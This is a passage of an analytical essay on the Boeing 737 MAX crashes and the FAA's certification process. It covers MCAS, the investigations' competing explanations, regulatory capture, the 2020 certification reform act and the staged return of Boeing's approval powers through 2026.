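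MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes as the pilots tried to keep the aircraft in the air. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In their final report, published in October 2019, the Indonesian investigators concluded that relying on one sensor had left the flight control system vulnerable to a single failure. They also found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after only two activations if the pilot did nothing to counter them. MCAS had also activated on the aircraft's previous flight, with a different crew, who landed safely.

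On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin for pilots, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive. Neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked for more information.

Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi in clear weather. MCAS again received a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor. It activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian investigators published an interim report on 9 March 2020.

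The National Transportation Safety Board compared the two accidents with Lion Air's earlier flight and found that the three crews had responded in different ways, none of them as Boeing assumed when it rated the danger of MCAS. On 13 March 2019, the FAA became the last aviation authority to ground the 737 MAX.

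## What the investigations blamed, and whether delegation was the cause

The official reviews of the 737 MAX largely agreed that MCAS relied on one sensor, that pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and that the FAA approved the software without understanding it. They disagreed about why the approval process failed, and their explanations point to different remedies. If Boeing's employees had too much authority, the FAA should take some of it back. If the rules let everyone examine individual parts without considering the whole aircraft, taking authority back would change little. If Boeing deceived the agency, even a stronger regulator might have missed the problem.

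Some people put more of the blame on the airlines and their crews. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Lion Air mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor the day before flight 610 crashed, and the photographs he offered as proof showed a different aircraft. On the next flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported some warnings afterwards but not this step, so the crew of flight 610 did not know about it.

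These failures mattered, but they do not explain a second crash at a different airline. The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical fault before take-off, and the captains of both flights had more than 5,000 hours on Boeing 737s. Regulators certify aircraft partly to ensure that they can survive broken sensors and airline mistakes.

### Excessive delegation and a captured regulator

The committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months, collected about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. They concluded in September 2020 that excessive delegation to Boeing had eroded the FAA's oversight, and called the agency's failures the "pernicious result of regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

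The investigations' best evidence against delegation was the conduct of Boeing's authorized representatives. One had asked colleagues about a faulty sensor and repeated activation, the two problems at the centre of both crashes, but did not tell the FAA. Their best evidence of regulatory capture was a series of cases, including the one over the rudder cables, in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

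Many FAA employees shared some of these concerns. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organization, surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff for a report drafted in February 2020. Of those who responded, 43 percent believed the FAA delegated too many certification activities to industry, and 49 percent believed the agency would not address safety concerns or incidents. Among certification staff, 54 percent said the agency did not delegate appropriately.

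The staff answered while several bodies were investigating their agency, and delegation affects their own jobs, so the survey cannot show how good the delegated work was. But 34 percent also cited fear of retribution as a reason employees did not report safety issues. Boeing's representatives had expressed a similar fear in the company's 2016 survey. Safety concerns could therefore go unreported at either Boeing or the FAA.

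Delegation and capture are separate explanations, and taking work back from Boeing may not change the outcome if the FAA managers who become responsible for it favour Boeing, as happened with the rudder cables. FAA employees also made several of the decisions that let MCAS through. They agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual, and they kept responsibility for the two relevant safety analyses until the last months of the project.

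The FAA had also written the guidance behind Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or little more than one degree in four seconds, which looks manageable. After ten seconds the stabilizer would have reached the 2.5-degree limit. An FAA engineer who followed that guidance might well have accepted the assumption, as Boeing's representatives did.

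### A review of the changes, but not of the whole aircraft

After the crashes, the FAA set up an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), put more weight on the certification process than on who carried it out. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, led 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the European Union. None of the FAA's members had worked on certifying the MAX. The FAA limited the review mainly to the flight control system, and the members spent two weeks examining documents held by Boeing.

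The panel found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rule on changed products. That rule worked well for separate changes but did not require anyone to analyse how the changes interacted across the aircraft, or how together they would affect a crew. Many MAX documents were revisions of documents for the older 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them.

One of the newer regulations requires a company to show that trained crews can safely use the cockpit equipment. According to the official description of the certified design, this regulation applied to the whole aircraft, but Boeing and the FAA had applied it only in part. Boeing did not identify MCAS as something that had to comply, so nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with it.

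The panel also found that Boeing submitted its summary of possible failures too late for the FAA to influence the design, at about the time the agency was ready to authorize its own test flights. The details, including important assumptions, remained in Boeing's internal documents. Even if the FAA had kept more of the approvals, its engineers could not have questioned assumptions that Boeing had not sent them.

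The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety", provided that the FAA is adequately engaged and supervises the work. On the MAX, however, the agency knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's work independently. The panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

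An independent reader might have caught a problem with one calculation in the safety assessment. A failure that Boeing rated as hazardous could have a probability of no more than about one in ten million. Boeing met that limit partly by including a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as one in ten thousand. The panel said this was not a standard industry approach. In its view, the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was not a basis for calculating the risk of a failure.

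The panel judged that FAA involvement would have helped, but it did not establish this. In the dispute over the rudder cables, FAA specialists were deeply involved and their managers still overruled them. Still, the evidence suggests that who understood MCAS mattered more than who signed the final documents. Delegation had affected that understanding too, because it moved much of the knowledge into Boeing and left the FAA with few experienced engineers who could ask Boeing for it.

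Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee's staff replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice within five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". Hart wrote to the FAA, more mildly, that meeting every rule does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe.

The FAA's separate duty to rule out unsafe features should have covered that gap. The panel was also unsure whether the MAX had met all of the individual rules. It thought parts of the flight control system might count as a stall identification system, which makes a stall unmistakable to the pilots, for example by pitching the nose down. FAA guidance does not allow a single failure to trigger such a system by mistake, but a single failure could trigger the MAX's.

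### Whether a new type certificate would have helped

Critics of the MAX often argued that Boeing should have had to certify it as a new type. The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process rejected this argument in its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). Secretary of Transportation Elaine Chao had created the committee of five aviation safety experts, led by Lee Moak, an airline captain, and Darren McDew, a retired Air Force general. The committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether a new type certificate would have made a difference. It reported that each expert it asked said a new certificate would not have led to more rigorous scrutiny and "would not have produced a safer airplane".

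The reasoning is sound but limited. A new certificate would have required Boeing to recertify the parts of the older 737 that had not changed and had flown safely for years. MCAS was new, so it should have received the same scrutiny either way. The committee also pointed out that amended certificates are common. It counted 13 amendments for the 737 and 43 for the Airbus A320 family, although many of the Airbus entries differ only in engine version.

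However, the experts were considering the same design under a different certificate. A new certificate would have required Boeing to meet current standards across the aircraft, and the MAX's system for alerting crews to failures did not meet all of them. Both MAX crews faced several confusing warnings at once, so a modern alerting system might have helped them. Boeing might also have decided that updating a 1967 design to current standards was not worth the cost and built a different aircraft. The international panel wanted the FAA to set criteria for when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements and the company must change it or apply for a new certificate.

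The Special Committee accepted part of this criticism. It found that nobody had been required to assess the safety of the whole system in operation, and it asked the FAA to consider how successive changes affect one another and the crew. On these points its recommendations resemble the international panel's.

The two groups differed more over delegation. The committee called the system "appropriate and effective" and warned against dismantling it. It counted about 7,500 designees and 1,340 employees in the FAA's certification service, and argued that without delegation the agency could not keep up with new designs. It also rejected critics' description of delegation as self-certification, because strict FAA oversight extended the agency's process to more experts. This defence depends on that oversight being strict, which the earlier audits and the MAX itself had put in doubt.

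The committee looked for improvements and described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory". According to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*, Moak said the members had no specific examples of undue pressure on designees, but acknowledged that they had no mandate to investigate. Three months earlier, the international panel had reported signs of such pressure at Boeing, and had said that the FAA office supervising the company made a formal finding on the subject after interviewing unit members. The committee had met the panel, and recommended only that the FAA and industry address concerns about "potential undue pressure".

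Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Chao the day after the committee delivered its report, saying that the report "falls short" and that aircraft certification clearly needed improvement (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell to Chao*, 2020).

### What the safety record can show

The committee's strongest evidence was that American flying had become far safer while the FAA relied heavily on designees. Between fiscal years 1996 and 2019, deaths on US air carriers fell from 80.9 to 0.6 per 100 million passengers boarded. This is good evidence against the idea that delegation generally makes airliners dangerous.

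These figures are weaker evidence that delegation was working well by the time of the MAX. They leave out both MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in fiscal year 2019, because the airlines were foreign. Adding those deaths to the American figures, with about a billion passengers a year, would raise the rate from 0.6 to about 35 deaths per 100 million passengers. That would be an unfair measure of American airlines, but it shows how much the rate depends on which country's airline is flying when an American-certified aircraft crashes.

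The starting year also makes the fall look steeper, because the crashes of ValuJet flight 592 and TWA flight 800 killed 340 people in 1996. The committee itself credited the improvement to technology, training, procedures and oversight, and GAO had found that design was a factor in only a small share of accidents. These other changes could easily hide the effect of a gradual loss of scrutiny during design approval.

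The delegated share was already about 95 percent for the Boeing 747-400 in 1989, close to the 94 percent at four manufacturers in 2018. By these rough figures, it changed little while the death rate fell, so delegation cannot explain much of the improvement. Nor does the lower death rate show that the later move to supervising whole companies was harmless.

The record of the aircraft Boeing certified after its ODA unit began work in 2009 is more relevant. The committee named the 787, the MAX and the 777X as programmes that used the unit. The FAA grounded the first two after they entered service, the 787 for battery fires and the MAX after two fatal crashes. Two aircraft are far too few for a statistical test, and work on the 787 began under the older arrangements, but the long-term death rate does not offset the two groundings.

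### Whether Boeing deceived the FAA

Federal prosecutors offered a narrower explanation than any of the reviews. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. It alleged that two Boeing technical pilots learned in November 2016 that MCAS could operate at low speed and hid this from the FAA office that evaluates pilot training. The office then left MCAS out of its training report.

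Boeing admitted responsibility for the pilots' acts and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, a $500 million fund for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. In return, the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. The department also stated that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

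Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, was the only person prosecutors charged. In November 2016, he had written to a colleague that he "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors treated the message as proof that he had learned the truth by then and kept quiet. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022.

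The acquittal means prosecutors did not prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but it does not show that the FAA had the information it needed. If his lawyers were right, the failure extended further into the company, because the person who told the agency about MCAS did not know what Boeing's engineers had built. The House committee's staff also described a wider "culture of concealment". One of their examples was a cockpit alert meant to show that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing knew the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft but kept delivering them without telling the FAA or the pilots.

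The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off a MAX in flight, the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to maintain a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms that December. Under a new agreement in 2025, Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion and avoid a conviction. O'Connor dismissed the charge at the government's request in November 2025, although he doubted that this served the public interest.

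Boeing could have deceived the FAA even without delegation. The FAA had not delegated the evaluation of pilot training to Boeing, and an FAA official made the decision about the manual. But the agency had other ways to learn the truth, since its test pilots had flown with the enlarged version of MCAS. A regulator that does some of the checking itself has a better chance of noticing when a company's account is incomplete, but only if its offices share what they learn.

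### How Europe relies on manufacturers

If heavy reliance on manufacturers were enough to cause such a failure, Europe would be at risk too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that most aviation authorities delegate in some form, and the European system trusts companies at least as much as the American one does. To obtain a type certificate for an airliner, a company must normally hold a design organization approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), as Airbus does.

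To qualify, the company must have its own system for controlling designs, in which engineers check compliance evidence that they did not produce. Unlike members of an American ODA unit, these engineers do not act for the government. The company declares in its own name that the design complies. EASA then decides which parts of the evidence to examine, based on how new and complex the feature is, how serious an error would be, and how well the company has performed. It accepts the rest without making its own finding. The company may also approve minor design changes on its own.

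This resembles the "applicant showing only" approach that the FAA and industry once described as the final stage of their reforms, and Congress told the FAA in 2003 to develop something similar. Its advantage is that everyone knows whose opinion they are reading. No employee has to represent both the company and the government, and EASA cannot count a company engineer's signature as its own check.

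The other difference is how the regulator decides what to review. The international panel could not tell how the FAA's Boeing office chose which items its staff would review, whereas other authorities had published guidelines based on how critical or new an item was. The panel thought MCAS should have counted as new because it differed so much from the version on the Air Force tanker. But the FAA's own order also told staff to weigh complexity and risk, so published criteria would not have been enough unless someone told the regulator that MCAS had changed.

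Europe's record does not prove that its system is better. EASA also approved the MAX in March 2017, relying largely on the FAA's work. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 operated by Qantas pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring at least 110 passengers. Australian investigators found that its software could not handle one pattern of false angle-of-attack readings from a single unit. European authorities had approved the A330 before EASA existed. The aircraft had two other sources of data and recovered, which suggests that its design mattered more than the design of the approval system.

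### Gradual decline or deliberate choice

Researchers who study accidents often explain this kind of failure as a slow decline that the people involved do not notice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave one version in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided there was enough margin and accepted the risk, and then used the accepted damage as the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance, and in her account it happened while the engineers were following the rules.

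The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described the pressures behind such changes in a 1997 paper. An organization has to avoid going broke, overloading its staff and having an accident. Managers constantly push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, and both pressures move the organization closer to an accident. The budget and the workload are easy to see, but nobody knows exactly how close an accident is until it happens.

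Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, added in *Drift into Failure* (2011) that regulators often contribute to the decline by approving each small step. One of his cases is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed in 2000 and killed 88 people after a screw that moved the stabilizer failed. When the aircraft type was new, its manufacturer recommended greasing the screw every few hundred flight hours. By the late 1990s the airline was greasing it about every 2,500 hours, after a series of extensions that the FAA had accepted.

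These theories explain parts of the MAX story well. Hart described how MCAS grew from a "relatively benign" system into a much more aggressive one, and Boeing judged the later version largely by assumptions it had made for the earlier one. The FAA was also under the pressures Rasmussen described. It was short of staff, had been told to save money, and faced companies that lost money when they waited. Over the years its engineers stopped doing work such as approving test plans, and the agency's knowledge declined without anyone deciding that it should.

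But people warned about the decline repeatedly, so the history of delegation does not fit a theory of unnoticed decline. Brooks warned about it in 1973, outside experts in 1980, the FAA's own reviewers in 1989, GAO in 1993, the inspector general in 2011 and 2015, and the unions in 2017. The warnings were clear before the crashes, and several said the FAA was losing the ability to check what it delegated.

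Vaughan's work offers a partial answer. Engineers had also objected on the night before Challenger's launch, but their managers wanted firmer proof than the engineers could give. Critics of delegation had a similar problem. They could show that oversight was weak, but seldom that weak oversight had made a particular airliner unsafe. GAO thought the process generally produced safe designs, and the inspector general's auditors called delegation essential. Each review that ended without radical change could then become a reason for confidence in the system. By 2020 the Special Committee was citing the 1973 inquiry as part of a history in which Congress had "reviewed and consistently approved" it.

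This still leaves out the people who made the decisions. The FAA adopted the 2005 rule despite the objections it had read, and Congress told the agency in 2018 to delegate fully. Both gave their reasons publicly. So delegation expanded mostly by choice, while the FAA's loss of expertise looks more like the decline that Rasmussen and Dekker describe. The Special Committee found that the FAA had not carried out many earlier recommendations, and blamed bureaucratic inertia or regulatory obstacles. Better ways of detecting a decline would have added little, because the agency already had the warnings and was free to keep delegating without acting on them.

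## Boeing's approval powers taken away and given back, 2019 to 2026

The FAA began taking work back from Boeing before the investigations had finished. On 26 November 2019, with the 737 MAX still grounded, the agency stopped letting Boeing's ODA unit issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. From then on, an FAA employee had to make the last check before each delivery.

That check could not have stopped MCAS, which was part of the approved design. But while Boeing repaired the MAX, the FAA also made the findings of compliance for the design changes itself and required Boeing to document how they affected the speed trim system, according to HSToday's account of a later inspector general's review. The FAA completed this recertification on 18 November 2020. This arrangement covered only that project, and Boeing's unit kept its wider authority over designs.

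In early 2021 the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for four 787s, according to a Reuters report in the Daily Times, *New Boeing 787 inspections signal tougher FAA oversight*. On 15 February 2022 it took over issuing them for all 787s. The problem was in manufacturing. Boeing joins the 787's fuselage from sections made at several sites, and its engineers require workers to fill any gap at a joint that exceeds 0.005 inches, about the thickness of two sheets of printer paper, across a span of five inches. In 2019 Boeing began finding gaps above this limit. The resulting delivery delays, which began in 2020, added up to nearly two years.

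### What Congress changed in December 2020

Congress responded to the crashes with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which became law on 27 December 2020. The Act removed the 2018 instruction to delegate fully and repealed the FAA's 2003 authority to certify design organizations, which the agency had never used, according to a summary from Senator Cantwell's office.

Under the 2005 rule, an experienced company could eventually choose the members of its unit with little FAA involvement. Since 1 January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each person a design company selects before they can join its unit, and it may not delegate that decision to the company. The FAA has 30 days to accept or reject each candidate. It can withdraw an approval at any time and for any reason, whereas removing someone took a year of argument in a fuel-system dispute that auditors described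 in 2011. Congress also told the agency to review existing unit members at airliner manufacturers against new minimum qualifications.

The company still picks and pays the candidates. The FAA can check a candidate's qualifications and enforcement record in 30 days, but it will have a harder time learning whether that person gives in to pressure.

Under another provision, before the FAA delegates a finding of compliance or the review of a safety assessment for a critical system on an airliner, it must review and validate the assumptions about how people will behave. A system is critical if its failure, alone or combined with other failures, could be hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as hazardous, so this rule would have required the FAA to examine the four-second assumption, which came from its own guidance, before delegating the stabilizer analysis.

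The rule has two weak points. The FAA may exempt matters it considers routine, and the company usually makes the first judgement of how serious a failure would be. If engineers rate a failure one grade below hazardous and nobody corrects them, the rule does not apply.

The disclosure duties address what the FAA did not know about MCAS, and they apply regardless of what the agency has delegated. A manufacturer must submit the design details, intended functions, possible failures and safety assessment of any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots. It must also disclose any handling problem that needs software to meet the rules, and any failure that it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic. It must then tell the FAA about any new information or design change that would materially alter what it submitted. Under these duties, Boeing would have had to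 report that MCAS could now move the stabilizer more than four times as far, and the FAA would have had to ensure that the pilots' manual described the system.

A company that knowingly breaks these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of delaying an airliner. An individual has more to lose, because the FAA must revoke the airline transport licence of any pilot who knowingly makes a false statement on these matters for a manufacturer. The duties cover only the most serious systems. For example, if the electrical unit above the cabin doubled in weight, the manufacturer would have to report it under this provision only if a broken bracket could have hazardous results.

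Congress also made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's delegated work. It defined interference as blatant or egregious behaviour, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think was meant to improperly influence the member. Interference also includes a member having other duties that conflict with the delegated work. A manager's remark about how long an approval was taking probably would not qualify.

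Unit members must report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA, so the company still learns of the problem first and writes the first account of it. But neither the company nor the FAA may now forbid members to contact FAA staff, and the FAA must assign its own advisors to members who make findings at the large airliner and engine manufacturers. This restores some of the direct contact that Boeing's designees had with the FAA before 2009.

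Two other provisions concern the FAA's internal decisions. When a company applies for a type certificate for an airliner, the agency must convene specialists in fields such as flight controls, software, human factors and pilot training. They recommend in writing which findings the FAA should not delegate, and the agency must answer each recommendation in writing. FAA employees and companies can also appeal a certification decision to senior officials, who must give written reasons for their ruling. A specialist who lost an argument like the one over the MAX's rudder cables could formally appeal, although the agency's leaders would still make the final decision.

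Congress ordered an expert panel to examine the companies that hold ODAs for designing and building airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. Congress gave the panel 24 seats, shared among NASA, the FAA, labour unions, airlines, other ODA companies and independent experts. A recommendation needed the support of 18 members, so no single group could pass one alone.

### What the FAA has carried out

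The FAA was supposed to convene the panel within 30 days, but according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*, it appointed the members in January 2023, about two years late. The panel published its report on 26 February 2024. It found that Boeing's arrangements still made retaliation against unit members possible, and that this affected how well those members could do their delegated work. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

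Congress had also ordered a rule requiring manufacturers to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and reducing risks before they cause an accident. It wanted manufacturers to have these systems by the end of 2024. The FAA published the rule in April 2024 and gave existing manufacturers until 28 May 2027 to comply.

Boeing had promised to build a safety management system in its 2015 settlement with the FAA. The agency approved the company's manual in 2020 and audited the system once, in June 2021, finding no violations. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that his auditors had asked Boeing how violations found in its factories fed into the system. Boeing's representatives replied that they handled those violations in a separate quality system,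 which was not connected to the safety management system.

Approval of unit members began on the date Congress had set. In May 2024 Congress extended the $3 million a year in funding for these approvals, and the FAA's regular briefings on them, until 2028, according to the U.S. Code. Congress wrote the limit on delegating critical systems as a direct prohibition on the FAA, so it needed no new regulation.

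The FAA was slow to carry out the Act's provisions on interference. It issued instructions to ODA companies in September 2022, 21 months after the Act became law. Boeing proposed changes to its procedures manual that December, but the changes did not require the company to give the FAA key details about each allegation. The FAA took more than two months to point this out, and Boeing did not publish an approved manual until June 2023.

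By the time of the audit, Boeing had reported 34 allegations of undue pressure. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days. After the new manual, Boeing told the FAA about allegations within seven days, down from an average of almost six months. But it still left out details the agency needed to judge its investigations, so FAA staff had to write and ask for them. In September 2023 the FAA added another layer of internal review to make its decisions more consistent, which lengthened the time allowed from 30 days to 75.

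These delays weaken the most important protection in the Act. A unit member who reports a manager and waits a year for the government's answer spends that year working for the same company, perhaps under the same manager. Colleagues deciding whether to report something will see this.

### The attempt to return the certificates in 2023

In May 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the usual five. Ian Won, BASOO's manager, wrote to Boeing that the agency would use the time to check for improvements in areas including interference, independence and the prompt correction of faults. Senator Maria Cantwell quoted his letter in one of her own, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025).

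Fifteen months later, FAA officials who supervised Boeing's factories asked their superiors to let the unit issue airworthiness certificates again. By then the agency had made more than 900 airworthiness inspections, and the official who drafted the request had seen "a steady improvement" in Boeing's aircraft. The inspector general's auditors fitted a trend line to that official's own data on the 737 and found that the average number of problems per inspection was rising by 0.091 a month, or nearly three more problems per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. The trend was very unlikely to be due to chance. For the 787, the auditors counted only three FAA inspections before the request, too few to show any trend.

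The figures did not support a claim of steady improvement. The increase in recorded problems does not prove that the aircraft were getting worse, because inspectors may find more as they gain practice. When the auditors asked for the FAA's criteria for returning the power, officials said that criteria existed but could not produce them. They referred instead to Boeing's approach to showing that its production was stable and free of undue pressure.

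The managers behind the request also did not know about the FAA's open investigations into undue pressure at Boeing, although a reorganization in March 2023 had put the groups that oversaw the company under the same management. This gap was serious because FAA managers thought unit members were most likely to come under pressure at the final inspection, the last step before Boeing can deliver an aircraft. When Boeing's unit did these inspections, the company could present an aircraft at any time, even if the member lacked time to examine it properly. The FAA had since required Boeing to schedule inspections in advance.

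The auditors recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for returning any approval powers to Boeing, with input from the team that oversaw the ODA. The FAA agreed and promised the criteria by 30 September 2025.

### The door plug

Senior officials had not yet decided on the request when, on 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that airlines use as an emergency exit when they fit more seats. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier.

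The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report traced the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Workers there had opened the plug so that others could replace damaged rivets nearby. A photograph taken after the repair showed the plug closed, with no bolts in the three visible locations. The board's final report, adopted in June 2025, blamed Boeing for not giving factory workers the training, guidance and supervision they needed to follow the company's process for removing parts. That process is meant to ensure that someone records each removal and puts the parts back. The board also faulted the FAA, whose audits and enforcement had not made Boeing correct repeated failures in the process.

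Only FAA employees had been able to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX since November 2019, so the FAA, not Boeing's ODA unit, made the last check on this aircraft and certified it with the bolts missing. The cabin lining would normally hide the bolts by the time of a final inspection. *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal on the later return of Boeing's powers, attributes their withdrawal to this accident, but the FAA had taken over issuing certificates for both models years earlier.

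The accident instead brought a wider crackdown, described in the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and barred Boeing from expanding MAX production. In February it sent more inspectors to Renton and told Boeing to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems. Boeing delivered the plan on 30 May. In testimony published by the Department of Transportation (2024), the FAA said that the plan would not end its closer oversight and that Boeing's safety culture had to change.

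### The return in stages

Boeing's ODA was due for renewal again in May 2025. In April, Cantwell wrote to the FAA's acting head to ask whether Boeing had met the conditions in Won's letter and which criteria it would have to meet before regaining any powers. She pointed out that the agency would decide on the renewal months before its own deadline for setting such criteria. The FAA renewed the ODA in May for another three years.

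On 26 September 2025 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA said this would let more of its inspectors watch critical stages of assembly and check that employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution.

The FAA (2026) announced on 17 July 2026 that Boeing would regain the power in full from 20 July. It reported "comparable production quality findings" over the previous eight months in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the agency did. It published no figures with the statement and listed no criteria that Boeing had met.

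### What alternating weeks can test

The FAA had a good reason to run a trial. Managers who supported the return in 2023 had told the auditors that they could not judge Boeing's protections against undue pressure until its employees did final inspections again. Alternating weeks also allowed a better comparison than one year against the next, because a general rise or fall in production quality affects both groups when they inspect aircraft from the same factories in the same months.

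If Boeing's unit members had been approving aircraft without checking them properly, they would probably have recorded fewer problems than the FAA's inspectors. The similar results are therefore some evidence that they were checking properly, at least during the trial. The strength of this evidence depends on details that the FAA left out of its announcement, including how many aircraft each side inspected, how close the results had to be to count as comparable, and whether a loose fastener counted the same as a missing one.

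The main limitation of alternating weeks is that the two sides inspected different aircraft, so the results show how many faults they found but not how many they missed. Suppose a Boeing unit member and an FAA inspector had separately examined the same aircraft and each found four faults, two of which were the same. Each would have caught half of what the other caught, which suggests that each finds about half of all faults and that the aircraft had about eight (4 × 4 ÷ 2). This estimate assumes that the two work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. It would be too low if both tended to overlook the same things, such as bolts behind a cabin wall. Without any overlap to compare, reports of four faults per aircraft from each side could not show whether the aircraft actually had four faults or forty.

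Very serious faults are also too rare for a short trial to measure. If one aircraft in a thousand left the factory with a fault as dangerous as the missing bolts, there would be about a 74 percent chance that none of 300 aircraft had it, in which case careful and careless inspectors would get the same result.

Boeing also wanted the power back and knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so its managers had good reason not to pressure unit members during those eight months. They will have less reason once deliveries fall behind schedule and no comparison is running. The FAA could check this by continuing to reinspect a random sample of the aircraft that Boeing certifies, without telling the company in advance which ones.

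A final inspection reveals little about how the factory makes the parts. When a manufacturer first produces a part, it is supposed to measure the part against the design to show that its process works, and repeat this until the part passes. The inspector general's auditors found that Boeing could document a successful check for only one section of the 787's fuselage when deliveries began in 2011. That section was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did not do its first check until it had made 533 sections. The FAA manager responsible for 787 production did not know that the checks were missing, although the agency and Boeing had spent years working on the gaps between sections.

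The FAA could learn even less about design approval from the trial, because the inspectors had no reason to ask whether the design was safe. A MAX built perfectly to its 2018 design, with MCAS relying on one sensor, would have passed in either the FAA's week or Boeing's. To learn whether Boeing's unit can now be trusted with design findings, the FAA would need a different test. For example, its own engineers could review a random sample of the safety assessments that unit members had approved, then compare the two groups' conclusions and the assumptions each had questioned. The trial began four months after the ODA was renewed, so it could not have informed that decision either.

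### Whether the FAA should have given the power back

The best argument for letting Boeing certify aircraft again is that FAA inspectors could spend less time on certificates and more on auditing production. They certified the aircraft that lost its door plug, but the mistake had happened earlier, on the factory floor. According to DOT OIG, they seldom audited outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, so they missed jobs such as pressurizing and moving aircraft, which Boeing does when fewer people are at work. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and the FAA had no complete record of which ones it had audited. Boeing also has a legitimate interest in delivering aircraft without waiting for a government inspector, and the FAA returned the power gradually and can take it back.

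This argument depends on the FAA using its inspectors' time well, which it also promised to do when it expanded delegation in earlier decades. At the 737 factory, the FAA recorded 107 violations related to inspection and testing in three fiscal years and classified only three as systemic. When inspectors classify a violation as isolated, Boeing does not have to look for its root cause. In one case, they classified a fault in the work instructions as isolated, even though workers used the same instructions on every aircraft. More hours on the factory floor will not help much if inspectors keep classifying violations this way.

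The FAA had promised to correct many of these weaknesses, but it returned the power to Boeing before several of the fixes were due. It had given itself until September 2027 to decide whether its software could identify repeated violations and to properly account for Boeing's suppliers. It had until March 2028 to train inspectors on the new systems. Boeing's own deadline for its safety management system is May 2027. Senator Tammy Duckworth, who then chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, had already accused the FAA of trying to recreate the permissive policies that had let Boeing sell flawed aircraft (Office of Senator Duckworth, *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*).

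Letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again was still defensible, because the FAA's final check had added less safety than it appeared to. The agency could have justified the decision much better by publishing the trial's results and the criteria it had used. The renewal of Boeing's ODA in May 2025 matters more, because it covers the kind of design findings that went wrong on the MAX. It also has less evidence behind it, since it was not based on any comparison of Boeing's judgement with the FAA's. The FAA has better legal tools than it had in 2017 for deciding which of those findings to keep for itself, but it still has to use them on each project.

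### New standards, and what they may let the FAA delegate

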